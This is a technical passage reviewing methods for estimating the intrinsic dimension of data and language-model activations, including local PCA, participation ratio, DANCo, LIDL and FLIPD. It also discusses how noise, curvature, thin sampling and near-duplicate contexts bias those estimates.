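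Other rules give different counts for the whole curve. Keeping the eigenvalues that exceed the average gives 2 if the activation space has six dimensions and 6 if it has 4,096, because the extra zero eigenvalues lower the average. Cutting the spectrum where the ratio between consecutive eigenvalues is largest gives 6 if noise adds a variance of less than 0.025 in every direction, and 2 otherwise.

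Binnie and colleagues compared eight rules, with their default settings, on synthetic manifolds of known dimension, using 5,000 points and neighbourhoods of 80. On a 12-dimensional manifold in 72 dimensions, the estimates ranged from 11.1 to 23.3, and the 5 per cent rule gave the highest. On a one-dimensional helix, the 5 per cent rule gave the correct dimension, while another rule gave 3. On a six-dimensional manifold, two of the rules gave the correct dimension only within a narrow range of thresholds. Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux report better results for local PCA with the 5 per cent rule, which often outperformed most alternatives in their experiments on mainly synthetic data.

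The analyst can also estimate the dimension without a threshold. Points spread evenly through a flat d-dimensional ball of radius R have variance R²/(d + 2) in each of its d directions. The analyst can therefore divide the measured eigenvalues by R² and choose the dimension q whose predicted pattern, q values of 1/(q + 2) followed by zeros, fits them best. Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux also describe a curvature-adjusted version, CA-PCA, which models the neighbourhood as a quadratic surface instead of a flat one. Before making the comparison, it adds back the variance that the tangent directions lose to curvature.

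Every version of local PCA gives an estimate of at most k, because a point and its k neighbours span at most k directions. An estimate close to k may therefore reflect the neighbourhood size rather than the data. This limit matters little for curves and surfaces, but it makes local PCA a poor choice for data with hundreds of intrinsic dimensions.

### Counting directions without a threshold

Several measures replace the yes-or-no decision about each eigenvalue with a weighted count. Let pᵢ be the share of the total variance along direction i, with p₁ the largest. The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, or 1/Σpᵢ². The stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest eigenvalue, or 1/p₁. The entropy-based effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly the variance is distributed.

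If n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, all three measures equal n. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the participation ratio has an advantage over the ordinary rank because a tiny additional eigenvalue raises the rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio.

The table gives the values for the three-harmonic curve, whose shares are 0.35, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The last column adds 100 noise directions, each with a variance of 0.001.

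| Measure | Formula | Three-harmonic curve | With weak noise in 100 more directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Number of non-zero shares | 6 | 106 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σ pᵢ² | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Stable rank | 1/p₁ | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The measures disagree because they give different weight to small shares. The rank counts a direction with 5 per cent of the variance the same as one with 35 per cent. Squaring the shares makes weak directions count for less, and the stable rank depends only on the largest share. Without noise, all three weighted counts fall below the true span of 6 whenever the variance is uneven. With noise, the entropy-based rank can exceed 6, because many negligible directions together add a lot of entropy.

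None of these measures gives the number of directions that a linear decoder needs. Rounding the participation ratio to 4 would suggest a block that omits the third harmonic, and rounding the stable rank to 3 would also omit one of the second harmonic's two directions. Letting the feature's strength vary raises the intrinsic dimension from 1 to 2 but doesn't change the measures, because it multiplies all six eigenvalues by the same factor and leaves their shares unchanged.

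Published values can also differ because papers compute them differently. If the shares come from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, the entropy-based rank of the curve is 5.5 rather than 4.5. Subtracting the mean can also change the result. A circle of radius 1 displaced by 3 units out of its plane has a participation ratio of 2 with the mean subtracted and 1.2 without, and its span dimension is 3. The comparison by Binnie and colleagues lists participation ratios of 0.0 and 0.6, but the formula cannot give less than 1, so their software must use a different convention.

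### Correcting the participation ratio for small samples

The participation ratio is too low when computed from few samples. For activations of length 1 with mean zero, such as those on the three-harmonic curve, Σpᵢ² equals the average squared dot product of two independently drawn activations, which is 0.27 for this curve. The usual calculation on a sample of P activations averages over all P² pairs, including the P pairs that match an activation with itself. These self-pairs have a squared dot product of 1, which raises the expected average to 0.27 + 0.73/P. The participation ratio is then about 2.9 for 10 activations and 3.6 for 100, instead of 3.7.

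The bias is much larger when the true value is high. For a sample of P inputs and Q neurons, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

1/(naive estimate) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true value),

assuming that the activations have similar lengths and that all three quantities are large. If the true participation ratio is 100, then 100 inputs to a layer with 4,096 neurons give an estimate of about 49. The result depends on the sample almost as much as on the model.

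Their correction leaves out the self-pairs. They write the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio as averages of products of activations, and include only the products in which all the inputs differ and all the neurons differ. Each average is then unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias. Subtracting the mean requires products that involve four different inputs, so the method needs at least four. Researchers can usually read every neuron in a language model's layer, in which case they need to correct only for the sampling of inputs.

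Chun and colleagues first tested the correction on synthetic data with 50 true dimensions and added noise. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, whereas the naive estimate depended strongly on the numbers of inputs and neurons. In four sets of brain recordings, whose true dimension is unknown, the corrected estimate changed least as they discarded data. They also applied the correction to Llama 3, using the activation at the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the naive estimate was far below the corrected one.

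A further extension removes noise by combining two recordings of the same inputs. The noise must average to zero and be independent between recordings, so that it cancels when the formula multiplies a value from one recording by a value from the other. A language model returns the same activation whenever it processes the same text, so a second pass would not help. The nearest equivalent to two recordings would be activations from two unrelated passages in which the feature has the same value.

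The corrected participation ratio can also measure intrinsic dimension when restricted to a small ball around each point. This is local PCA with a weighted count. On synthetic data from a curved manifold with noise, Chun and colleagues found that this local version approached the true dimension as the ball shrank, while TwoNN greatly overestimated it and the uncorrected local version underestimated it. The result relied on paired recordings to remove the noise. The method also requires the distances between all pairs of points, which makes it slower than TwoNN.

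### Angles between neighbours

An analyst can estimate the intrinsic dimension d from the angles between the lines that connect a point to its neighbours, because random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. The squared cosines of the angles between one direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared cosine of the angle between two random directions is 1/d on average. For large d, the angle has a standard deviation of about 1/√d radians around 90 degrees, which is about 18 degrees for d = 10 and 6 degrees for d = 100.

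The simplest such estimator, ABID, sets the average squared cosine equal to 1/d (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026, *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*). On a straight line, all neighbours lie in the same or opposite directions, so every squared cosine is 1 and the estimate is 1. ABID's estimate, the reciprocal of the average squared cosine, is the participation ratio of the neighbours' displacements if we scale each displacement to length 1 and leave out self-pairs.

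Expected simplex skewness (ESS) uses areas or volumes instead. In its basic form, it takes the triangle formed by the centre of a neighbourhood and two of its points, and divides the triangle's area by the area it would have if the two sides meeting at the centre were perpendicular. This ratio is the sine of the angle at the centre. For points spread evenly in a ball, its expected value is 0 in one dimension, 0.64 in two, 0.79 in three, 0.91 in six and 0.92 in seven. ESS averages the ratio over many triangles, giving more weight to those with long sides, and interpolates between these reference values to estimate the dimension. The values get closer together as they approach 1, so distinguishing high dimensions requires a very precise average, but a neighbourhood of 100 points provides 4,950 triangles to average over.

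ESS was among the best methods in the survey by Binnie and colleagues. On synthetic benchmarks, it performed well in high dimensions, varied little between samples and needed little tuning, but no method was consistently accurate on the nonlinear manifolds. According to Johnsson's *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, the manual for a software package that includes ESS, noise and curvature must be small within the neighbourhood.

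DANCo (dimensionality from angle and norm concentration) combines angles with distances. Ceruti, Bassis and colleagues introduced it in *DANCo* (2012) because estimators based on distances alone tend to underestimate the intrinsic dimension d when it is high. For each point, DANCo calculates the ratio of the distance to the nearest neighbour to the distance to neighbour k + 1, and the angles between all pairs of the k nearest neighbours. It then fits the mean and concentration of a von Mises distribution, a bell curve for angles, to those angles. Ceruti and colleagues show that the concentration approaches d as d grows.

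DANCo estimates the dimension by comparing these statistics with those of simulated data rather than by applying a formula to them. For each candidate dimension, it simulates the same number of points in a ball, calculates the same statistics and measures how far they are from those of the data. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. DANCo adds the divergences for distances and angles and selects the candidate with the smallest total. Because the simulated and real samples are the same size, the errors caused by having too few points should largely cancel. Huang and colleagues add that distances tend to underestimate the dimension and angles to overestimate it, so combining them also helps.

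The cancellation depends on the data resembling a ball. Binnie and colleagues found that a distance-based estimator, the correlation dimension, was already accurate for sets of rotation matrices, so a correction for underestimation would have made it worse. Huang and colleagues found a second problem when activations vary in length. They generated synthetic data with 70 true dimensions in a 100-dimensional space and multiplied each point by a random amplitude. The original DANCo estimated 22.8 dimensions. A version that ignores differences in the average angle estimated 66.7, and the original estimated 71.9 after they divided out the known amplitudes. In four image classifiers, the two versions' estimates differed by 100 to 214 dimensions at the layer where the dimension peaked. Features in language models also vary in strength, so DANCo could be similarly misleading there.

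Angles offer little advantage for a single feature that forms a curve or a surface, because the approximations behind DANCo hold only in high dimensions and distance-based methods already work well in low ones. Angles are more useful for entire layers, where the dimension may be large, but DANCo is slow there because it has to simulate a dataset for every candidate dimension. Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues (2022) excluded it from their comparison in *LIDL* because it would have run for several weeks on data with thousands of dimensions. A faster version replaces most of the simulations with precomputed curves.

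### Adding noise to a learned density

LIDL, the method that Tempczyk and colleagues propose, does not use neighbours at all. Suppose the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold in a space of D dimensions, and we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation δ to every point. Along the manifold, the noise moves points away from any given location and moves others in to replace them, so the density there hardly changes. In the D − d perpendicular directions there is nothing to replace the points that leave, and the density falls in proportion to 1/δ for each direction. For small δ, the density ρ at a point on the manifold therefore satisfies

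log ρ = (d − D) log δ + constant.

In a plane, for example, doubling the noise leaves the density unchanged if the data fill an area, halves it if they lie on a line, and quarters it if they all lie at one point.

To use this relationship, LIDL adds noise of several sizes to the dataset and trains a separate density model on each noisy version. The models are normalising flows, neural networks that transform simple random numbers into data through reversible steps and can therefore compute the density at any point. LIDL then fits a straight line to log ρ against log δ at the activation of interest and adds D to the slope to obtain d.

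The noise level δ sets the scale in units of distance, whereas the scale set by a number of neighbours changes with the sample size. Directions in which the data vary by much less than δ do not count towards the dimension. Tempczyk and colleagues suggest making δ at least ten times the standard deviation of any noise the analyst wants to ignore. But δ must also be small compared with the radius of the manifold's bends. On a circle of radius 1, using exact densities, they found only small errors up to δ = 0.2. Above that, the estimate rose too high, then fell towards 0 for much larger δ. Together these limits imply that the noise on such a circle should have a standard deviation of at most about 0.02.

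On synthetic data with up to 4,000 dimensions, LIDL was usually within 5 per cent of the true value, while most of the other methods failed above 100 dimensions. It also correctly gave 0 for a set of identical points, on which most other estimators failed to converge. When Tempczyk and colleagues moved these points apart very slightly, the other estimators gave about 2, the dimension of the surrounding plane, while LIDL could still recover 0 with a larger δ.

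A relative error of 5 per cent is small when the intrinsic dimension is close to D, but large for a curve in a high-dimensional activation space. If D is 4,096 and d is 1, the true slope is −4,095, and an error of 0.1 per cent in the slope changes the estimate by about 4. Projecting the activations onto a small subspace first would reduce this problem, but the analyst would need to know which subspace contains the feature.

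### Reading the dimension from a diffusion model

Training a separate model for each noise level is expensive. A diffusion model, which learns to generate data by removing noise from them, covers all noise levels at once. It learns the score s, the gradient of the log density, which points from a noisy location towards more probable ones. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, use the score to calculate the slope in LIDL directly. For the simplest type of diffusion model, their estimator, FLIPD, is

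d̂ = D + σ²(tr ∇s + ‖s‖²),

where σ is the noise level and tr ∇s adds up how quickly each component of the score changes along its own axis. On a flat manifold with even density, the score is zero at the point itself, and each of the D − d perpendicular directions contributes −1/σ² to tr ∇s. The formula then gives D − (D − d) = d.

FLIPD needs one trained model and no line fitting. Calculating tr ∇s exactly takes about D evaluations of the network, but random probes can approximate it with far fewer. Kamkari and colleagues report that FLIPD outperformed earlier methods on synthetic data and was fast enough for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, at resolutions of about a million pixel values. For natural images, the estimates gave a sensible ranking by complexity, but they depended on the diffusion model's architecture, so they are not reliable counts of dimensions.

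Normal-bundle methods count the directions perpendicular to the manifold. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) shows that at low noise the score vectors near a point span these perpendicular directions. The analyst adds a little noise to the point many times and collects the score vectors at the noisy locations in a matrix. The number of large singular values is the number of perpendicular directions, and subtracting it from D gives d. Kamkari and colleagues give the recommended number of vectors as 4D. For one activation with 4,096 dimensions, the analyst must evaluate the network 16,384 times and then decompose a 4,096 × 16,384 matrix.

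*Losing dimensions* (2024) modifies the method by measuring the score along mutually perpendicular directions around the point, which gives a square matrix. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses the stable rank instead of counting singular values, because training and sampling errors can make an exact count unreliable. But the stable rank is also biased here. Even if the scores are spread equally over all directions perpendicular to the manifold, a sample of 4 × D vectors produces a largest eigenvalue about 2.25 times the average. The stable rank would then be less than half the number of perpendicular directions, and the estimate of d would be far too high unless the analyst collected many more vectors.

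Tempczyk et al. and Kamkari et al. tested their methods on synthetic data and images, so their results do not show how accurate the methods would be on language model activations. The amount of training data needed is also an obstacle for individual features. LIDL's synthetic comparisons used 10,000 points per dataset, and *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* trained its diffusion models for synthetic data on 100,000. A modest amount of text yields that many activations from a layer, but a feature recorded 100 times provides only 100 points, which is still enough for TwoNN or local PCA to distinguish a curve from a surface.

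## How noise, curvature and thin sampling bias the estimates

A hundred activations can distinguish a curve from a surface only if they lie close to the curve or surface and their neighbourhoods are nearly flat and evenly filled. Noise raises most estimates, while sparse data in many dimensions lower them. Curvature can raise or lower an estimate, depending on the estimator and the shape. These errors can cancel, so a correct estimate on a test dataset does not prove that the method is sound.

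### Noise

Suppose a feature traces a circle of radius 1 in a 4,096-dimensional activation space, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 shifts each coordinate independently. The noise along any one axis is a hundred times smaller than the radius, but its squared length over all the axes is about 4,096 × 0.01² = 0.41. It therefore moves each activation by about 0.64, nearly two-thirds of the radius.

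Two activations have separate noise, so the squared distance between them grows by twice this amount. If D is the number of dimensions, σ the standard deviation of the noise and c the distance between two points on the circle, the measured distance t satisfies

t² = c² + 2Dσ² = c² + 0.82.

Even two activations with the same feature value are about 0.91 apart. The number of neighbours grows in proportion to c, but a neighbour-based estimator can only measure how fast it grows with t. On a manifold of dimension d that is nearly flat over the distance c, the estimate is therefore about

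d̂ = d(1 + 2Dσ²/c²).

For the circle, this gives estimates of 1.8 at c = 1, 4.3 at c = 0.5 and about 21 at c = 0.2. In three dimensions, the same noise would add only 0.0006 to the squared distance, and the estimate at c = 0.2 would be 1.015. Tests on synthetic data in a few dozen dimensions therefore show much less bias from noise than an analyst should expect in a language model.

Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux measured the effect of noise on 1,000 synthetic points from a five-dimensional sphere in ten-dimensional space. They used neighbourhoods of 100 points, or 10 for DANCo, and averaged over 100 samples. They used spheres of radius 1 and 0.1, but the estimators depend only on relative distances, so the results for both radii can be put in one sequence by expressing the noise as a share of the radius.

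| Estimator (true dimension 5) | No noise | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levina–Bickel | 4.66 | 4.87 | 5.39 | 6.59 | 7.78 |
| TwoNN | 4.94 | 5.90 | 7.41 | 8.76 | 9.40 |
| DANCo | 5.90 | 7.17 | 8.41 | 9.61 | 10.00 |
| Local PCA, 5 per cent rule | 5.96 | 6.00 | 9.18 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| CA-PCA | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.99 | 7.32 | 9.94 |

TwoNN is among the best methods on clean data but among the worst on noisy data, because it relies on the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours, and those distances consist mostly of noise. The Levina–Bickel estimate rises more slowly with noise, but its accuracy at moderate noise is partly luck, because it starts too low and passes through the true value of 5 when the noise is between 6 and 7 per cent of the radius.

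Collecting more data can increase the bias from noise. When Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux enlarged the sample from 500 to 2,000 points on a noisy one-dimensional helix, the TwoNN estimate rose from 2.77 to 3.01 and the CA-PCA estimate from 1.73 to 2.54. With more points, neighbours are closer together but the noise stays the same size, so it accounts for more of the distance between them.

The number of extra dimensions in the surrounding space matters as much as the amount of noise. Binnie and colleagues added noise to 2,500 synthetic points from several manifolds. Local PCA performed very well on a ten-dimensional sphere in 11 dimensions, with or without noise, but there it could overestimate by at most one. It greatly overestimated the dimension of a six-dimensional sphere in the same space. When the surrounding space had many more dimensions than the manifold, even noise with a standard deviation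 of 0.01 changed some estimates significantly. The correlation dimension was least affected by Gaussian noise. Outliers did less harm than noise, and most estimates hardly changed when the researchers moved 125 of the points far away.

### Curvature and local PCA

An arc of a circle of radius R departs from its tangent line by s²/(2R) at a distance s along the arc. If points fill the arc evenly from −r to r, their variance along the tangent is r²/3. The variance of the departure is r⁴/(45R²), so the ratio of the false variance to the true one is

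r²/(15R²).

At r = R/2, the variance along the false direction is 1.7 per cent of that along the true one. The ratio reaches 5 per cent at r = 0.87R, and at or above that value of r the 5 per cent rule gives two dimensions instead of one.

On the five-dimensional sphere, without noise, local PCA made the same error as the neighbourhoods grew. Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux obtained average estimates of 5.00 with 20 neighbours, 5.18 with 50 and 5.96 with 100. With 200 or more, the estimate was exactly 6.00 in every sample, which is the sphere's span dimension. An analyst looking for a plateau across neighbourhood sizes could easily settle on 6, because that is the longest and most stable stretch of the curve. CA-PCA, which allows for curvature, gave 5.00 throughout.

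A second synthetic manifold more closely models a feature that combines several cyclic quantities. It consists of three loops, each in its own plane, so it spans six dimensions. Three angles locate any point on it, so its true dimension is 3. With 1,000 points, neighbourhoods of 100 and nearly circular loops, local PCA gave 6.00 and CA-PCA 5.41, against 3.39 for the Levina–Bickel estimator and 3.02 for TwoNN. When the loops wobbled strongly, both PCA methods gave 6.00, the Levina–Bickel estimator 4.54 and TwoNN 3.32. Neighbourhoods of 100 points were too large for CA-PCA here. When Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux chose the neighbourhood size separately for each sample, CA-PCA gave 3.24 to 3.44 on three versions of this manifold with only 500 points, and came within 0.01 of the true dimension with 2,000.

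How a surface bends also affects the estimates. Binnie and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and counted the points at which each method estimated three dimensions instead of two. For local PCA, the errors appeared first on the inner side, where the surface is saddle-shaped, and spread outwards as the neighbourhoods grew. The Levina–Bickel estimator's errors showed no such pattern and became rarer with larger neighbourhoods.

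### Curvature and neighbour-based estimators

Curvature makes the straight-line distance between two points shorter than the distance along the manifold. A ball of a given radius therefore contains a greater length of a curved line than of a straight one. On a circle, the neighbour count grows slightly faster than the ball's radius, so the estimated dimension exceeds the true value of 1. It is 1.02 for neighbours half the circle's radius away and 1.10 for neighbours one radius away.

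Higher-dimensional spheres have a second effect, which works in the opposite direction. Their surface closes up on the far side, so that there are fewer new points to find as the ball grows. On a d-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the density of neighbours at a straight-line distance c is proportional to

cᵈ⁻¹ × (1 − c²/4)^((d − 2)/2).

A flat manifold would give only the first factor. The second factor is greater than 1 on a circle, which raises the estimate, and less than 1 for every d above 2, which lowers it. At d = 2 the second factor's exponent is zero, so curvature doesn't affect the estimate on an ordinary sphere at any distance.

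For the five-dimensional sphere with neighbourhoods that contain a tenth of the points, the formula gives a Levina–Bickel estimate of 4.62. The estimator's own upward bias at k = 100 raises this to about 4.67, and Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux measured 4.66. On the two-dimensional sphere they measured 2.02, and the same small bias explains almost all of the excess over 2. They also varied the sphere's radius from 0.001 to 100, and no estimate changed by more than 0.02. Curvature matters only relative to the size of the neighbourhood, and with a fixed number of points the neighbourhoods grow in proportion to the radius.

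These results cannot provide a general correction, because an estimate can be too low for one manifold and too high for another of the same dimension. Binnie and colleagues compared two six-dimensional manifolds, a sphere and the set of rotations of four-dimensional space, using 2,500 points from each. As the neighbourhoods grew, the Levina–Bickel estimate fell below 6 on the sphere and settled above 6 on the rotations.

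### Thin sampling in high dimension

If N points evenly fill a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, a smaller ball around its centre needs a radius of N^(−1/d) to contain one point on average. With 10,000 points, the point nearest the centre is therefore about 0.01 away in two dimensions, 0.22 away in six and 0.63 away in 20. Bringing it to within 0.1 takes 10ᵈ points, which is 100 in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in 20. With far fewer points than that in 20 dimensions, even TwoNN, which uses the smallest neighbourhoods available, assumes that a region spanning most of the dataset is flat and evenly filled.

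The table shows how this affected the estimates for spheres of increasing dimension in tests by Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux, which again used 1,000 synthetic points and no noise.

| True dimension | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levina–Bickel | 2.02 | 3.85 | 8.08 | 13.23 |
| TwoNN | 2.01 | 3.95 | 9.27 | 16.43 |
| DANCo | 2.11 | 4.18 | 11.16 | 19.86 |
| Local PCA, 5 per cent rule | 2.00 | 4.91 | 10.98 | 20.80 |
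| CA-PCA | 2.00 | 4.00 | 10.24 | 20.99 |

Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux describe the last three methods as quite robust to increasing dimension. This overstates the robustness of local PCA. A 10-dimensional sphere spans 11 dimensions, so its estimate of 10.98 nearly matches the span dimension instead of the intrinsic dimension. CA-PCA's estimate also shifts from the intrinsic dimension to the span dimension as the data become thinner. This error is easy to miss on a sphere because the two dimensions differ by only one, but they would differ by five on a curve that spans six dimensions.

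Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, plotted TwoNN and Levina–Bickel estimates against the true dimension of manifolds over a much wider range than earlier demonstrations had covered. The amount by which the estimates fell short grew drastically as the true dimension rose. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the earlier demonstrations understated the problem by stopping at low dimensions, while neural networks now produce vectors with thousands of entries. Many papers respond by calling their estimates lower bounds, which would be safe if thin sampling were the only source of error, but noise can push an estimate above the true value. Lower bounds also can't be used to compare two sets of activations unless the shortfall is similar in both.

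Adding data reduces the bias from thin sampling only slowly in high dimensions. Quadrupling the number of points halves the distances between neighbours in two dimensions, but shortens them by only 7 per cent in 20. On an evenly filled 20-dimensional ball, increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 points raised the TwoNN estimate from 15.5 to 16.2.

Edges also lower the estimate. For a point on a line segment at a distance a from the nearer end, the neighbour count grows in proportion to the radius until the radius reaches a. Just beyond that, only one side contributes new neighbours, and the local estimate drops from 1 to 0.5 before slowly recovering. In high dimensions, most points are close to an edge. The outer tenth of the radius contains 19 per cent of a disc but 88 per cent of a 20-dimensional ball. With 2,000 points, TwoNN gave 4.97 for the five-dimensional sphere, which has no edge,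 and 4.76 for a solid ball of the same dimension. This bias affects features such as age, whose scale has ends, but not cycles such as weekdays.

### An estimator for undersampled data

Neighbour-based methods become unreliable above about ten dimensions because they depend on the shortest distances, which are the hardest to sample (Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo, 2019, *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*). PCA needs far fewer points, roughly d log d, but gives the correct dimension only for flat data. Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo's estimator, the full correlation integral, uses distances of every length.

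The method subtracts the mean from the data and scales every point to length 1, so that the points lie on a sphere. It then plots the fraction of pairs that are less than a distance r apart, as a function of r. For points spread evenly over a sphere, this curve has a known S shape, which gets steeper as the dimension rises because the distances concentrate around √2. Fitting the curve gives the dimension of the sphere, and adding 1 restores the dimension lost in the scaling.

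On flat synthetic cubes of 5 to 1,000 dimensions, about 100 points were enough for an average error of around 1 per cent, even when there were fewer points than dimensions. When noise was added to a 40-dimensional cube of side 1 in a 60-dimensional space, the estimate stayed at 40 up to a noise level of about 0.1 per coordinate, but jumped to 60 by about 0.2.

This accuracy depends on the data spreading equally in all directions. For points of length 1 with mean zero, the spread of the distances depends on the average squared dot product, which is the reciprocal of the participation ratio. When the variances are uneven, the fit should therefore return a value close to the participation ratio. For the whole three-harmonic curve, that would be about 3.7, which is neither its intrinsic dimension nor the dimension of its span.

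To handle curved data, Erba and colleagues apply the fit to neighbourhoods of different sizes and look for plateaus in the estimated dimension. They tested this version on two intersecting cubes with 20 and 30 dimensions, a strongly curved six-dimensional manifold in 12-dimensional space, and artificial images of blobs that varied in five ways.

| Method | Cubes (20 and 30) | Curved manifold (6) | One blob (5) | Three blobs (15) |
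|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation dimension | 12.5 | 5.9 | 5 | 13.5 |
| PCA on all points | 20 and 30 | 12 | 40 | 40 |
| PCA at several scales | 20 and 30 | 9 to 12 | 2 to 10 | 6 to 31 |
| Full correlation integral at several scales | 20 and 30 | 6 | 5 | 15 |

The last row is less conclusive than it looks. Plateaus around different points had different heights because strong curvature raised some of them, and Erba and colleagues took the lowest as the answer. They chose this heuristic on datasets whose dimension they already knew, and they say it needs more study. The lowest plateau would be the wrong choice where thin sampling or an edge of the manifold lowers the estimate.

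### Uneven density and near-duplicate contexts

The values of a concept rarely occur equally often. Recent years appear in text far more often than ancient ones, so the points on a manifold of years would crowd together at one end. Uneven sampling biases the estimate at peaks and troughs in density. At the peak of a bell curve, neighbours become scarcer in both directions, and counting those within half a standard deviation gives an estimate of 0.92 instead of 1. In a trough the estimate is too high. A steady gradient causes no bias, because the extra neighbours on the dense side make up for the missing ones on the other.

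These errors are small in low dimensions. Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux drew 2,000 synthetic points from a skewed distribution on the five-dimensional sphere, and the TwoNN estimate was 5.01. But on the 20-dimensional sphere, uneven sampling lowered the estimate from 16.74 to 6.36. The estimate on the 10-dimensional sphere was 6.42, so the TwoNN estimates no longer distinguished 10 dimensions from 20. Local PCA gave 6.4 for both. CA-PCA was somewhat more accurate, giving 8.3 for the 10-dimensional sphere and 11.4 for the 20-dimensional one.

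Near-duplicate contexts are a hazard specific to text. Two copies of a licence notice that differ only in a date can produce almost identical activations. Each is then the other's nearest neighbour, at a tiny distance, while its second neighbour is at an ordinary distance. This makes TwoNN's ratio of the second distance to the first very large and its estimate too low.

On a surface, the logarithm of the ratio of second- to first-neighbour distance should average 0.5. If a tenth of the activations have a near-copy 100 times closer than their next neighbour, the logarithm for those points is about 4.6. The overall average rises to 0.91, and maximum likelihood gives a dimension of 1.1. The original TwoNN paper recommends discarding the largest tenth of the ratios before fitting a line, which removes these points. But this raises the estimate only to about 1.3, because the discarded points still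 count in the fractions that the line is fitted to. The analyst has to remove one copy from each pair before computing the ratios.

If a passage recurs 50 times with small changes, its activations form a tight cluster in which all the nearest neighbours come from the same passage. The estimate then describes the variation among the copies, which may have many more dimensions than the feature. Exact duplicates are easy to find, but for near-duplicates the analyst has to decide how similar two contexts must be to count as copies.

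### The usable range of scales

The neighbourhood must be large enough for the feature's own variation to outweigh the noise, and small enough for the manifold to be nearly flat within it. Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux call this conflict the noise–curvature dilemma. The calculations above can be used to check whether any scale meets both requirements.

If noise and curvature may each raise a neighbour-based estimate by at most 10 per cent, the curvature limit for the circle of radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions requires neighbours no more than about 1 apart. With noise of 0.01 per coordinate, the noise limit requires 0.82/c² to be at most 0.1, so the distance c between neighbours must be at least 2.9. No two points on the circle are more than 2 apart, so no distance meets both limits. With noise of 0.002, distances from 0.57 to 1 would meet both.

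Local PCA has a similar problem. The true noise variance in each direction is a negligible 0.0001, but 100 neighbours span at most 100 directions, so the total noise variance of 0.41 is spread over those, at about 0.004 each. In the direction in which the arc bends, this noise adds to the false variance from curvature. According to the standard theory of large random covariance matrices, the sum exceeds 5 per cent of the largest eigenvalue for every length of arc, so the 5 per cent rule would never return 1, even if the analyst could pick the correct neighbours. With 1,000 neighbours the noise in each direction is ten times smaller, and the rule would return 1 for arcs that extend between about 0.23 and 0.85 to either side.

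The analyst can widen the range of usable distances by reducing the noise first. Over the whole circle, the variance along each of the two axes is 0.5, so PCA on all the activations can find the plane even from 100 points. Keeping only these two components leaves noise in two directions instead of 4,096, and neighbour-based estimates become usable down to distances of about 0.06. This works only if the feature varies more than the noise along every direction it spans. Weak harmonics may fall below the PCA cut-off, and other active features can contribute more variance than the feature itself.

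Thin sampling can leave no usable range of scales, even without noise. In a 20-dimensional ball with 10,000 points, the nearest neighbour is 0.63 of the radius away, so no small neighbourhood contains enough points. Very small scales would not help anyway. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the set of all activations a language model can produce from finite text has dimension zero in the strict sense, because finite vocabularies allow only a countable number of inputs. Any positive dimension therefore describes the activations at an intermediate scale.

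Some researchers accept this and estimate an effective dimension, the number of coordinates that adequately describes the data at a chosen scale. Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux note that the term has no standard definition. An effective dimension is meaningful only if the analyst reports the scale with it.

### Benchmarks and the choice of settings

An estimator's benchmark score depends on how the testers chose its settings. Binnie and colleagues compared each method's best result on a dataset, using settings chosen with knowledge of the true dimension, with its result when the same settings were used for all datasets. A large gap between the two is a sign of overfitting. Local PCA seemed to give the correct dimension every time, but mainly because some threshold always produced it, and an analyst who does not know a feature's dimension cannot tell which threshold that is.

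The gap was often small for TwoNN and Gride, especially on low-dimensional data without complicated bends. On manifolds with fewer than six dimensions, they often needed only 625 or 1,250 points, while local PCA and the Levina–Bickel estimator needed 2,500 to 5,000 to do as well. No method was satisfactory on curved manifolds with more than six dimensions.

Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux chose the neighbourhood size without using the true dimension, which makes the test fairer. Their procedure computes the estimate for a range of sizes and selects the three consecutive sizes at which it varies least, or averages over the whole range if no stretch is clearly more stable than the rest. On clean synthetic data, CA-PCA, local PCA, DANCo and TwoNN performed best. But the procedure favours sizes at which the estimate is stable, and local PCA's estimate is most stable when it has reached the span dimension.

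The estimators ranked differently on real data. One dataset contains 698 images of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels, the same length as an activation in Llama 3.1 8B. The images vary in two camera angles and one lighting direction, so their dimension should be 3. TwoNN gave 3.5 and the Levina–Bickel estimator 4.3, but local PCA gave 10.1 and CA-PCA 25.7. For images of the handwritten digit 1, which researchers believe to have 8 to 11 dimensions, CA-PCA gave 84.7. The original DANCo often returned an estimate close to the dimension of the surrounding space.

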